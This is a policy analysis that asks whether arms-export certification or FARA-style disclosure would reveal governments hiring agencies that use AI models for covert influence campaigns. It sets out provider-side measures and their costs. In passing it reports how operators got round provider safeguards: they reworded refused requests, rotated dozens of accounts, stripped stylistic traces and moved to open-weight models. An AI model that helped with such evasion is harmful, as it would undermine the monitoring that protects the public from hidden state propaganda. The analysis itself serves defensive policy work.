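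Enforcement is also harder across borders. An American court can fine a firm in Ohio and freeze its accounts, but the department would need Portugal's help to act against a firm in Lisbon, and Portugal might not regard failure to register as a crime. The RT employees are an even harder case because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

### Laws that governments use against critics

Foreign-agent laws are open to abuse because they let officials decide whose opinions count as foreign. Russia's 2012 law required non-governmental organisations to register as "foreign agents" if they took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. The authorities later extended it to media outlets and individuals. Since a new law took effect in December 2022, being "under foreign influence" has been enough, even without foreign money. Those on the register must attach a conspicuous notice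 to what they publish, including personal social media posts.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022) that Russia's original foreign-agent law violated freedom of association, partly because its terms were so vague that organisations could not predict how officials would apply them. Russian officials had defended the law by pointing to FARA.

Georgia borrowed more from the American text. In 2024 its parliament overrode a presidential veto to pass a law requiring organisations and media outlets to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power if more than a fifth of their money came from abroad. Large protests followed. In 2025 the ruling party passed another law, which it presented as a translation of FARA, with prison sentences of up to five years. The obvious targets were independent media and civil society groups that depended on foreign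 grants.

Defenders of FARA answer that it requires a real relationship between agent and principal, whereas Georgia's 2024 law required only foreign funding and Russia's current law does not require even that. The distinction is sound but limited, because Georgia's second law uses the same words as FARA and has different effects under a government that wants to silence its critics and courts that will not stop it.

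The United States has not always kept to the distinction either. In 1951 prosecutors tried the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois because his Peace Information Center had not registered, and the judge acquitted him. In a September 2025 memorandum, the president told counter-terrorism investigators to consider FARA charges against non-governmental organisations and Americans with close ties to foreign groups. Saul Ewing had found no resulting prosecutions by May 2026. One Senate bill would treat some non-profit groups as agents if at least half their funding comes from countries such as China or Russia. This resembles Georgia's funding test, but with a higher threshold and fewer countries.

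Critics also object to the case against leaders of the African People's Socialist Party and its allies. The defendants were acquitted of acting as Russian agents but convicted of conspiring to do so. *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026), an article in the socialist weekly *The Militant*, calls the August 2026 appeal ruling a blow to constitutional rights. The article attributes the conviction to FARA, although the charge was conspiracy under section 951. Prosecutors said that a Russian working with his country's security service had funded and directed some of the group's activities. The case still worries people who hold unpopular views, because much of the activity was political speech that would have been lawful without the Russian connection.

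Most of the risk that disclosure rules will be used against critics comes from vague wording. The words "request" in FARA and "influence" in the 2025 draft rule could both cover people who merely agree with a foreign government, although the draft would use "influence" only to deny an exemption to someone who already counts as an agent. A duty to disclose paid commissions from a government is much harder to use against a critic, because an official must first show that there was a commission. It would miss unpaid sympathisers but would clearly cover a content agency that invoices a ministry.

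## Would either scheme have exposed the state clients of AI-using agencies?

In most of the known cases, neither scheme would have exposed the state. Arms certification needs a signature from the government that receives the goods, and foreign-agent disclosure needs the hired firm to come forward. A state that hires an agency to stay hidden will not sign, and the agency often has its own reasons to keep quiet. Unlike licensing offices and the FARA Unit, model providers can watch the customer at work.

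| | Arms certification | Foreign-agent disclosure (FARA) | API access today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Usually the government receiving the weapons | The agency, under penalty of perjury | The agency, by accepting the provider's terms |
| Who checks | The exporting state's licensing office and embassies | The FARA Unit, with journalists reading the filings | The provider, and sometimes a cloud platform |
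| What they track | Weapons, by quantity and often serial number | Contracts, payments and published material | Accounts, prompts and answers |
| How long the relationship lasts | Until delivery, unless the buyer accepts inspections | As long as the agency works for the client | As long as the account is open |
| What they can revoke | The licence before shipment, and future licences | No supplies, though a court can order registration while the work lasts | Access, at any moment |
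| What a lie costs | Often only the next licence | Up to five years in prison if wilful | The account, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Whose law applies | The exporting state's | American law, for work within the United States | The provider's contract, wherever it sells |

### The state is the party in hiding

A licensing office that doubts an end-user certificate can call the government named on it. Suppose a model provider asked Harbour Lane, the hypothetical agency, for a similar certificate. The tourism ministry would readily sign for the beach posts, which carry its crest and need no checking. For the hospital posts, the interior ministry would have to confirm in writing that it was paying for sixty invented residents, a fact it hired a consultancy to hide. The provider would therefore get a certificate only for the tourism work.

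Arms traffickers also hide the real recipient. Liberia obtained weapons through Pecos without signing for them, because the papers named Guinea. But Guinea had a defence ministry that could deny placing the order. A content agency can instead name a consultancy, a trade association or a company that exists only on paper, and its contact there will confirm the story.

Without the state's signature, the provider has only the agency's, like an exporter relying on a private firm's end-user statement. That kind of document accompanied the Bosnian rifles that ended up in Iraq.

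Supporting documents are also easy to fake. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking operator in Bangui had forged letters from the Central African Republic's defence ministry, working from original design files. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as American lawyers and used ChatGPT to create attorney registration records and a New York State Bar Association membership card. A provider that accepted a scanned letter from a ministry might be accepting a forgery made with its own model.

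### Text has no serial number

An inspector with a delivery list can look for a missile by its number, but a provider tracing its text has to search for the words themselves, which sometimes works. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly. OpenAI recognised an article on a Ghanaian news site even though someone had removed the long dashes to hide its origin, garbling some of the text.

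Thoroughly rewriting the text would defeat this method, and even a perfect match ties the text only to an account. If a provider matched the hospital posts to Harbour Lane, it would know who wrote them but not who ordered them. It also could not tell how many comments were sold or posted, because an agency can sell one batch to several clients and post each comment a thousand times.

Accounts do not correspond one to one with clients either. The Kenyan marketer used one account for both politics and retail brands, and disguised one shop's promotion as ordinary tweets with a link in every fifth post. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found a single operator rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting one party, the Awami League. A declaration for each account would have combined the Kenyan marketer's political and retail work, and the operator in Bangladesh would have had to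 file 29 declarations for one job.

Some campaigns also spread across countries and models. In the case OpenAI named Trolling Stone, ChatGPT users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The Pakistani part was linked to a for-hire actor. A separate Russian-linked account placed articles on African news sites, and its user seems to have tried Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Even with perfect paperwork, no single provider would have had a complete record of that job.

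### A provider can watch and cut off

A licensing office makes its decision before the rifles leave, and afterwards someone else holds them. An AI provider can reconsider whenever the customer sends a request, and it may see material that no arms exporter receives. The Pakistani user in the Rudnev campaign asked ChatGPT for help carrying out someone else's instructions, which OpenAI could then read. The instructions were for each fake account to post 20 times a day and for the user to report progress daily. The user who wrote about Africa pasted in Russian-language edits and attributed them to a manager.

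Messages like these show that the person typing has a boss or a client, even if the messages do not name one. They are most useful to a provider that already has a statement from its customer to compare them with. For example, a pasted list of someone else's instructions contradicts a customer's declaration that it writes only for its own website.

The power to cut off access is limited because it falls on the agency. Germany can punish a government that broke its promise by refusing it an export licence, but Anthropic's ban on LKM, the French agency, did not apply to LKM's unnamed customers.

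A large state operation may not need the supplier. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally installed AI models, many of them Chinese.

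A ban would probably hurt a small agency more, since it may have built its whole production process around one model. The agency can also try to return under another name. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built tools to recognise it by its working habits.

### Disclosure law stops at the agency

FARA places its duties on whoever acts for the foreign client, so it does not require a company that sells the agent access to a model to ask who the client is. The provider can read the public register, but the law gives it no role in enforcement.

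The provider's own rules apply in more places than the statute does. Anthropic's ban on concealing sponsors covers a customer in Istanbul who writes for Malaysians, but none of the foreign-agent registers described earlier do. However, the provider cannot compel the customer to answer, and the most it can do on its own authority is close the account.

An agency risks far more by lying about a client in a registration filing than on a provider's form. Brad Parscale signed, under penalty of perjury, the June exhibit that Clock Tower X (2026) filed, and the form also refers to the federal crime of making false statements to the government. A registered agent who lies about a client therefore risks prosecution even if the work itself was lawful.

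### Proposals that borrow from either scheme

Governments have already adapted arms-style controls to AI, but they have applied them to chips and computing power. The US rule of January 2026, with its list of intended remote users, comes closest to an end-user certificate for a remote service. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule also included a promise not to pass goods on, as in the arms trade.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have cloud companies check their customers much as banks do. Schemes like this are meant to identify whoever uses the computing power. A ministry that buys finished articles from an agency uses none, so these schemes would not identify it.

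The most useful precedent for disclosure is the EU's political advertising regulation, which requires advertising firms to pass the sponsor's identity to the publisher. That could work for an AI-using agency if the duty also covered its model provider, but the regulation doesn't extend it to providers.

The providers' recommendations rely on neither scheme. OpenAI ended its June 2026 report by urging industry, governments and the public to stay alert for similar campaigns, and did not suggest that agencies should name their clients. Anthropic says it hopes its cases will help other developers recognise the same patterns. Both companies are asking for better detection, which suits the information they have.

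### Five cases, two schemes

The verdicts below are reasoned judgements, because no provider is known to have demanded a client declaration in any of these cases. They are based on a hypothetical rule, modelled on the arms trade, that would require business customers who produce political content to sign a statement naming the final client and the purpose. The provider would then contact the named client and compare the statement with the account's activity.

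| Case | Would the rule demand a declaration? | Would the provider catch a false one? | Did a foreign-agent law require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company | Yes, if LKM admitted that its work was political | Probably the purpose, probably not the clients | Unknown, because nobody has identified a client |
| BBS Bilisim | Probably | The purpose, yes | Probably not |
| Chinese firm with provincial clients | Yes, but an honest answer would end in refusal | Possibly its location, probably not the province | Probably FARA, on the Justice Department's untested reading |
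| Dark Clark | Yes, from the operators in Russia | Probably not at the start | Probably not |
| Clock Tower X | Yes, if it had an account | Yes, by checking the register | Yes, and it registered |

LKM Company ran the news sites itself, so it could have declared itself the final client and publishing the purpose, and confirmed both by telephone. Its use of Claude would have cast doubt on that purpose, since independent newsrooms do not normally rewrite one story in opposite political directions for different countries. But Anthropic worked out without any declaration that the sites were a front, and a declaration would probably not have named any state clients.

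If a foreign government paid for the articles aimed at Americans, FARA may have applied. There is no evidence that one did.

BBS Bilisim, an Istanbul company, presented its platform as a tool for cyber intelligence and for countering disinformation. It would presumably have written the same on a form, and a provider would have welcomed a customer of that description. But Anthropic saw software for running about a thousand fake accounts, which made each one behave like a real user for a while before using it. In its own documentation, BBS advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

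BBS might have had no client to name yet, because it was still pursuing its Malaysian contract. An arms manufacturer normally has a buyer before it applies for an export licence, but a software firm can build its product first and look for buyers later. A certificate for the first sale would therefore come after the model had helped build the software.

Foreign-agent law also fits the case badly. If a Malaysian politician or official was the intended beneficiary, the audience and the client were in the same country, and only the contractor was foreign.

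The Chinese firm's social media team, which posed as Americans worried about electricity bills, could not have signed honestly, because OpenAI does not serve customers in China. The operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and would have had to give a false address and name a false client. A check of the company's documents might have exposed the false address, but nobody at a provincial government would have had a reason to help OpenAI identify the client.

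OpenAI describes the arrangement as consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports the Chinese party-state's priorities in guiding public opinion. Such firms have a domestic client who wants the work done, so a foreign supplier's form would matter little to them.

The law probably required disclosure, if the FARA Unit is right that posts easily seen in the United States count as activity there. Registering would have destroyed the campaign, because its writers pretended to be Americans. A company in China that failed to register would face little risk of trial in the United States unless its staff travelled.

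**Dark Clark.** The operators in Russia held the ChatGPT accounts and would probably have named the Social Research Center as their client. The center had a website, dozens of published articles and employees who did not know about the Russian connection. A provider that phoned it would have reached either one of those employees or the invented Mia Clark.

Arms investigators could eventually find people at Pecos who knew what it was for. But the center's researchers had nothing to hide, so questioning them would have produced reassuring answers. A provider would have had to ask who paid their wages and trace the money back. Journalists needed leaked files to do that in the case of Politology. None of the foreign-agent registers described earlier covers a Russian operation aimed at readers in Peru or Argentina.

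The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed on the same day did not use an organisation. Antoniuk reports that seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Any of the seven could have signed a statement claiming to be a freelance writer with no client.

**Clock Tower X.** The firm's registration under disclosure law identified the state. It is not publicly known whether Clock Tower X used a commercial model to write its material, so a provider's declaration is hypothetical. If it did, the provider would have learned far more from the register than from an ordinary company check. Shaw found that three American firms working for Israel through Havas, the French advertising group, had all formed in the summer of 2025. A provider looking them up that autumn would have found almost no history.

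Poulson counted about 100 filings from Clock Tower X in the register by late 2025 or early 2026. Havas also appears as the intermediary in a filing from Show Faith by Works, a San Diego firm that promised the largest "Christian Targeting campaign in US History".

Disclosure worked less well for identifying the campaign's purpose. The June exhibit describes a campaign "to combat anti-Semitism", but Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) describes campaign material that presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict that Iran began in 1979. A provider that relied on the stated purpose would not have expected this material.

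The form would also need careful wording. Clock Tower X gave Havas as its foreign principal and mentioned Israel further down. A provider that asked only for "the client" might also have been told Havas, which would be accurate but would not reveal Israel's involvement.

In the five cases, the provider would have caught false purposes more often than false clients, mainly by monitoring the accounts. Providers already monitor accounts, so the declaration would have added little at the time.

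### What a false declaration is worth

A declaration might be worth having even if it deters nobody, because a false one could give the provider a reason to end the contract, a basis for a lawsuit, and evidence for prosecutors.

Providers rarely need help with the first of these, since they can already ban customers for deceptive use. Social networks can too. In 2024 Meta banned Stoic, a Tel Aviv marketing firm, from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter (Michigan Public, 2024). Meta could see the fake accounts, so it could act whether or not Stoic had lied on a form.

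The declaration helps most when the use looks innocent. Everything in Harbour Lane's hospital posts was true, and the copywriter never asked for anything deceptive. Suppose a reporter later traced the consultancy to the interior ministry. Without a declaration, the provider would have to show that Harbour Lane was involved in posting the comments under invented names. If Harbour Lane had signed a declaration that the client was a patients' group, the provider could act on the false declaration alone.

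The provider would probably recover little money in a lawsuit, because it would struggle to show what the lie had cost it. In WhatsApp's case against the spyware company NSO, the judge cut the damages sharply but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. A similar order could stop an agency from returning under a new account, but only if the court's orders had effect where the agency was based. That is realistic for LKM, which is in France, but not for the Chinese contractor.

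Prosecutors could gain more. Criminal penalties under FARA require a wilful violation, so an agency's best defence is that it did not know it was working for a state. A signed statement naming a false client, alongside an email from the real client, would greatly weaken that defence. The statement could also outlast the prompts, which OpenAI normally deletes within thirty days of a contract ending.

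False papers have helped investigators before. In the Pecos case, UN experts could compare the names, dates and quantities on the forged certificates with flight plans and bank records. The two certificates for one helicopter, which named different owners, were better evidence than no certificate. But by the time the papers helped, most of the weapons had already gone.

Some arms exporters have used certificates as proof of good faith, and a model provider could use signed forms in the same way. US export law guards against this by letting officials infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A declaration scheme without a similar standard might make providers less likely to investigate, since a signed form would give them an excuse not to.

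The other danger is that an unwitting person signs the form. If the Social Research Center had applied for its own account, the operators could have had a local researcher fill it in. That researcher would have made a false statement in good faith and been the easiest person to sue. Any penalty should therefore depend on whether the signatory knew the statement was false or ignored obvious signs that it was.

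Given that limit, a false declaration would matter most for agencies with something to lose. LKM had a registered name and a business in a country with working courts, so it could have lost customers and money if a lie were proven. Such firms might even refuse a job that required a false declaration. The operators behind Dark Clark had already invented a director and hidden their location, so they would have risked only an account by making another false statement.

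## What could providers require of agencies and resellers, and at what cost?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not require an agency to name its clients, but either company could add requirements. The table lists six, roughly from least to most burdensome.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who does the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of state clients | Nobody asks the agency whom it works for | Agency | Bank forms and EU advertising rules, with mixed results |
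| Flow-down clause | A reseller hides the agency from the provider | Reseller | An EU precedent, but no known AI case |
| Matching against public lists | The provider overlooks a client already on record | Provider | Would have worked for one of the five cases tested earlier |
| Checks triggered by behaviour | The agency lies or stays silent | Provider's investigators | Several published bans |
| Audit rights | Prompts do not show who paid | Auditor and agency | Arms inspections |
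| Sharing banned customers | A banned agency moves to a rival | Providers together | A few shared leads |

### Declaring state clients

A provider could ask business customers who produce political content who the final client is, and whether they are working for a government, a party or anyone acting for one. An honest agency could answer these questions in minutes.

Banks have long asked a similar question, because people open accounts on behalf of others. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines "beneficial owner" to include both whoever owns the customer and anyone on whose behalf a transaction takes place. A model provider needs this wider definition, because Harbour Lane, the invented agency, could name all its shareholders without mentioning the interior ministry.

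Swiss banks have customers sign a form naming the beneficial owner of the money, and a false statement can be a crime. Until the Swiss authorities abolished it in 1991, lawyers and some other professionals could use a different form, on which they confirmed that they knew the client but did not give the name. Lawyers can still withhold names in work covered by professional secrecy. In the United States, when a law firm pools its clients' money in one account, the bank can generally treat the firm as its customer and need not identify the clients.

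Content agencies would object that their clients expect confidentiality, but exempting all confidential clients would also exempt the agencies that a provider is looking for. As a compromise, the agency could tell the provider only whether a state is involved, and keep the client's name on file until the provider has a specific reason to ask for it. This would protect the plans of a client such as a tourism ministry, but it relies more heavily on the agency's honesty.

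The record in banking suggests that verification often fails in practice. In a 2022 review, the Task Force found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on beneficial owners, but only around one in ten applied them effectively. Banks also have the advantage of seeing money arrive from the client, while a model provider sees only the agency's payment for the service.

### What happened when the EU made advertisers name their sponsors

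The European Union's political advertising regulation is a closer comparison because it covers firms that make or place content. A firm must ask whoever orders an advertising service to declare whether it is political. The firm must keep a record for seven years of the sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, the amounts invoiced, and whether the money was public or private and came from inside or outside the EU. Asking whether the money is public would suit model providers, because an agency may know this without knowing which ministry approved the budget.

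The duty to verify is weaker. Firms must make reasonable efforts to keep accurate records, but must demand a correction only when a declaration is "manifestly erroneous". If Harbour Lane named the consultancy as the sponsor of the hospital posts, the declaration would not look manifestly wrong.

The regulation exempts the smallest firms from its record-keeping rule, but only if advertising is a marginal part of their business, so a three-person advertising agency still has to keep records. A model provider would have similar reason not to exempt customers by size, since one person ran the Bangladeshi fake-news operation that had 29 Claude accounts. Limiting the questions to political work would be a safer way to spare small agencies.

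The results so far are discouraging, though they provide little evidence about declarations themselves. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty for its decision to stop carrying such advertisements, which took effect on 6 October 2025. Google also left the market. Honest advertisers lost the most. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) estimates that German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. In Saxony-Anhalt's 2026 state election, the parties did effectively no digital advertising.

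Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, thinks the platforms would have stayed if the law had covered only transparency and advertiser verification, and not targeting. That is plausible, because Meta had required political advertisers to prove their identity since 2018, so identity checks alone probably did not drive it out. The group's claim that the loss of advertising helped the far-right AfD is more speculative. It rests mainly on the AfD's 2.75 per cent share of earlier spending.

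Some advertisers ignored the platforms' bans. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) tracked a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok before Hungary's election in April 2026. The page ran 121 paid political advertisements for five AI-generated videos in 50 days. Meta removed individual advertisements, but the operators republished the same videos under new advertisement numbers, by the next day in 96 per cent of observed cases. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements researchers reported to it.

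Meta acted on individual advertisements, although its opponent was running a campaign. A model provider that only blocks individual requests would have the same problem, because operators can reword a refused request, as operators at the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim did with Claude.

The EU may still make the declarations more useful. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot public database of online political advertisements, launched on 12 October 2026, will show who paid for them. In November, a commissioner met companies and others affected to review early experience and make compliance easier, as described in the Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*.

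### Binding resellers

A declaration does not help if the agency buys access from a reseller that never asks for one. The EU regulation addresses this by requiring firms in the advertising chain to write contracts that oblige the sponsor, or an agency acting for it, to supply the declaration and the supporting details. The firms must then pass this information on to the publisher, so the publisher can learn of a sponsor several contracts away.

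A model provider could write a similar flow-down clause for cloud platforms and app makers. It could also require them to attach a fixed code to each customer's requests, so that the provider could link one customer's jobs without learning the customer's name. The reseller would reveal the name only if the provider presented evidence of abuse.

The code would also ease the concerns of cloud platforms that sell competing models and will not want to give the provider their customer lists. For a small app maker, the main burden would be collecting forms from thousands of subscribers, most of whom never write about politics. It could instead ask for forms only from those who produce political posts in bulk.

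Enforcement is harder because a provider's strongest penalty is to end the reseller's contract, which would also cut off the reseller's honest customers and much of the provider's revenue. The unauthorised relays that carried traffic for Chinese laboratories would never sign such a clause. None of the cases described earlier was discovered through a reseller's contractual duty, so the argument for the clause depends on what it would let a provider see.

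### Matching customers against public lists

Providers can check their business customers, and those businesses' directors, against foreign-agent registers and sanctions lists. The provider does the work, and most agencies would not notice it. The checks address cases where a state's role is already public but the provider has not looked. The EU database could become another source, since the regulation requires it to be machine-readable and searchable.

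Name matching can flag the wrong person when two people share a name, and it can miss a blacklisted company that has changed its name. Providers could also misread a correct match. An agency that has registered under FARA has done what the law requires, and if providers closed the accounts of registered agents, agencies would have one more reason not to register. A sensible response to a match is to check that the agency's published work carries the required label.

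The provider must also decide which governments' lists to trust. A provider that treated Russia's register of "foreign agents" like the American one would help the Russian state single out its critics. Sanctions lists reflect the foreign policy of the countries that draw them up, so a provider that relied on American lists would scrutinize Iranian and Russian clients but might overlook clients from countries allied with the United States.

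The same suspicion applies to the providers' own judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed campaigns tied to the United Arab Emirates and to an Israeli firm, so they do not act only against American adversaries. But the US government was not the client in any of the cases described earlier, and it also runs covert campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to disparage Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. OpenAI's federal terms make an American government body harder to suspend than an ordinary customer. Providers could reduce the imbalance by applying the same written test to every state (whether readers are told who is speaking) and by publishing the number of investigations per country.

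### Checks triggered by behaviour

Even if an agency lies on a form and isn't on any list, the provider has a record of how the agency used the model. The provider's investigators can look for patterns in that record, then ask the agency who ordered the job and under what names the posts will appear.

Some request patterns are much more telling than others. Anthropic found that LKM, the French agency, demanded the same output format, length limits and three or four internal links in every article, but plenty of honest firms that write for search engines do the same. Requests connected with Rybar, a Russian influence network, were more revealing. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the main account's user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including running X and Telegram accounts and a network of amplifiers. The user also asked for seven tweets in one prompt,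 and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts.

The Rybar tweets also show why investigators should look beyond the model to where its output appears. A batch of seven tweets is a normal order from a marketing firm, but finding them posted under six names with no declared connection suggests deception.

Monitoring customers' behaviour has exposed more hidden operators than any form has. But the published reports cover successes and omit how many honest customers the same searches flagged, which largely determines whether a check is practical.

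### How many alarms would be false?

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 100,000 agency accounts, of which 200 secretly serve a state. Its automated check flags 70 per cent of those 200, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99,800.

The check finds 140 of the 200 hidden accounts but also flags 1,996 honest ones. If the provider closed all 2,136 flagged accounts, it would ban about fourteen honest agencies for each guilty one. The check wrongly flags only a small share of honest accounts, but there are so many of them that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones.

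Suppose a person reviews every flagged account by checking where the posts appeared and asking the agency about its client. The reviewer confirms 80 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 112 hidden accounts and about 100 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the confirmed flags are correct. At three hours per account, the reviews take about 6,400 hours, or the work of four people for a year.

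The provider could also run the check only on accounts that produce political content. Suppose there are 10,000 such accounts, including 180 of the 200 hidden ones.

| Method | Hidden accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check on all accounts | 140 | 1,996 | 7% |
| The same, then human review | 112 | 100 | 53% |
| Automated check on political accounts only | 126 | 196 | 39% |
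| The same, then human review | 101 | 10 | 91% |

The last method burdens honest agencies far less, but it misses about half of the hidden accounts. It also depends on the provider recognising political content, and a complaint about a delayed hospital might not look political.

Human review improves the results this much only if the reviewer has new evidence. Someone who reads the same prompts as the automated check will tend to make the same mistakes. In that case, the second stage adds work and gives the provider false confidence.

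The result also depends on how common hidden state clients are, which nobody knows. If there were 20 hidden accounts instead of 200, only about one in 144 flags from the automated check on all accounts would be correct. If the check ran every month and its errors were random, it would flag more than a fifth of honest agencies at least once a year. A flag therefore gives a provider good reason to question an agency but little reason to ban it.

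### Auditing agencies

When an agency's answers are inconclusive, a provider with audit rights could have an accountant inspect the agency's contracts and invoices. These could show who paid for the work, which is seldom clear from the prompts.

Experience in the arms trade suggests that audits work best on a small, suspicious group. American export checks of this kind found a problem in nearly one case in five. In the invented example, the provider would audit the 212 accounts left after human review of all flags, about 0.2 per cent of its agency customers. At an assumed $5,000 each, the audits would cost roughly $1.1 million. The provider should pay, because the 100 honest agencies among them might otherwise each pay more for the audit than they spend on the model in a year.

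An agency's files contain contracts with clients unrelated to the investigation. An independent accountant could protect those clients' confidentiality by reporting only whether a government or political party is paying for a particular job, directly or through others.

Even a thorough audit of Harbour Lane might identify only the consultancy named on the contract. The provider has no agreement with the consultancy and cannot inspect its books. It could, however, forbid agencies to do political work for any intermediary that refuses to say whom it represents. Harbour Lane would then have to turn down the hospital job or lie about it. If an agency refused the audit, the provider could close its account but would not learn who the client was.

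### Sharing banned customers

An agency banned by one provider can open an account with another the same day. Providers have sometimes shared leads, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer. Anthropic also gives industry partners technical traces, such as the hosting identifier that tied LKM's news sites to one account. Such traces help other providers recognise an operation even if the agency changes its name.

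Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, formally agreed in March 2025 to share information on flaws in models, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Their agreement, described in *FMF Information Sharing*, does not list influence operations. A relay that opens accounts with stolen cards would probably count as unauthorised access, but an agency that pays its bills and writes deceptive posts probably would not.

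The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared information successfully and would try to include other companies. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect Chinese rivals copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). So competitors can share leads about abusive customers when their own business is at stake.

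American antitrust law makes them cautious even then. If rivals share the names of customers and all refuse to serve them, it can look like an illegal boycott. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had not discussed how to counter copying because of antitrust concerns. Sharing facts and letting each company make its own decision is safer than agreeing on a common blacklist, but the legal line between the two is unclear.

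US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) notes that the statement did not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices, so AI companies remain cautious about sharing user data. State governments can also bring cases, and they oppose automatic protection for competitors who share information, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

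Private plaintiffs are a further risk. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case does not concern banned customers, and no court had ruled on the claim when it was filed, but it shows that companies can be sued for cooperating in the name of safety even if the government does not object.

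Congress may reduce the risk. A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that cooperate in good faith on six kinds of AI security risk, but influence operations are not one of them. One category covers "weaponization" of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. A large Chinese campaign might qualify, but a campaign for a Gulf state or a Congolese ministry would not. The law would make it easier for providers to share leads on some governments than on others. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt in September to pass an exemption.

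Privacy law also limits what providers can share with each other. Braverman (2014) noted in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that the statement did nothing to reduce liability under privacy laws. In the EU, a freelancer's name is personal data, so a provider needs a legal basis to give it to a competitor.

Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If the provider in the invented example circulated all 212 names left after human review, about 100 honest agencies could lose access to every major model at once. Providers could limit the damage by sharing only the evidence behind confirmed bans, letting agencies appeal, and removing old entries.

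### Would the clients simply move to other models?

An agency can switch to a provider that asks fewer questions. The Frontier Model Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, or any start-ups. The agency can also run an open-weight model and avoid providers.

OpenAI's February 2026 report shows that a refusal may do little to stop a state with its own resources. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. By the end of the month, the user had returned to ask for help polishing a status report, and the campaign was already under way. A monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm those experiments, but the posts it found online did not appear to come from its own models.

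The campaign had little visible effect. The user recorded that fewer than 150 of the unit's 50,000 or more posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. Platforms removed many of the accounts, and posts from little-known accounts usually go unread whoever writes them, so the low engagement does not show that local models held the campaign back.

One of these operators kept using ChatGPT, which is odd if they had Chinese models, and OpenAI does not explain it. One employee may have preferred a familiar tool, whatever the office had installed. That is likelier than a difference in quality, since any recent model can tidy up a status report. Losing an account also does such a user little harm.

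The Chinese contractor's team in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) may have cared more about quality, because it wanted posts that would pass as written by Americans. But Meserole testified that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk to four to six months, from 12 to 18 months.

Providers also have no record of operators who went to local models without first trying an American one, so the published cases cannot show how many clients stricter rules would drive away. A small agency that has built its routine around one model may be less likely to switch than a police force.

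Displacement also makes investigation harder. OpenAI learned about the Chinese programme, including the parts that ran on other models, because someone involved in it still had an account and wrote candidly. A strict declaration at sign-up might have sent that user elsewhere. Checks triggered by behaviour leave the account open long enough for a provider to learn from it, but the campaign may also benefit from using the model during that time.
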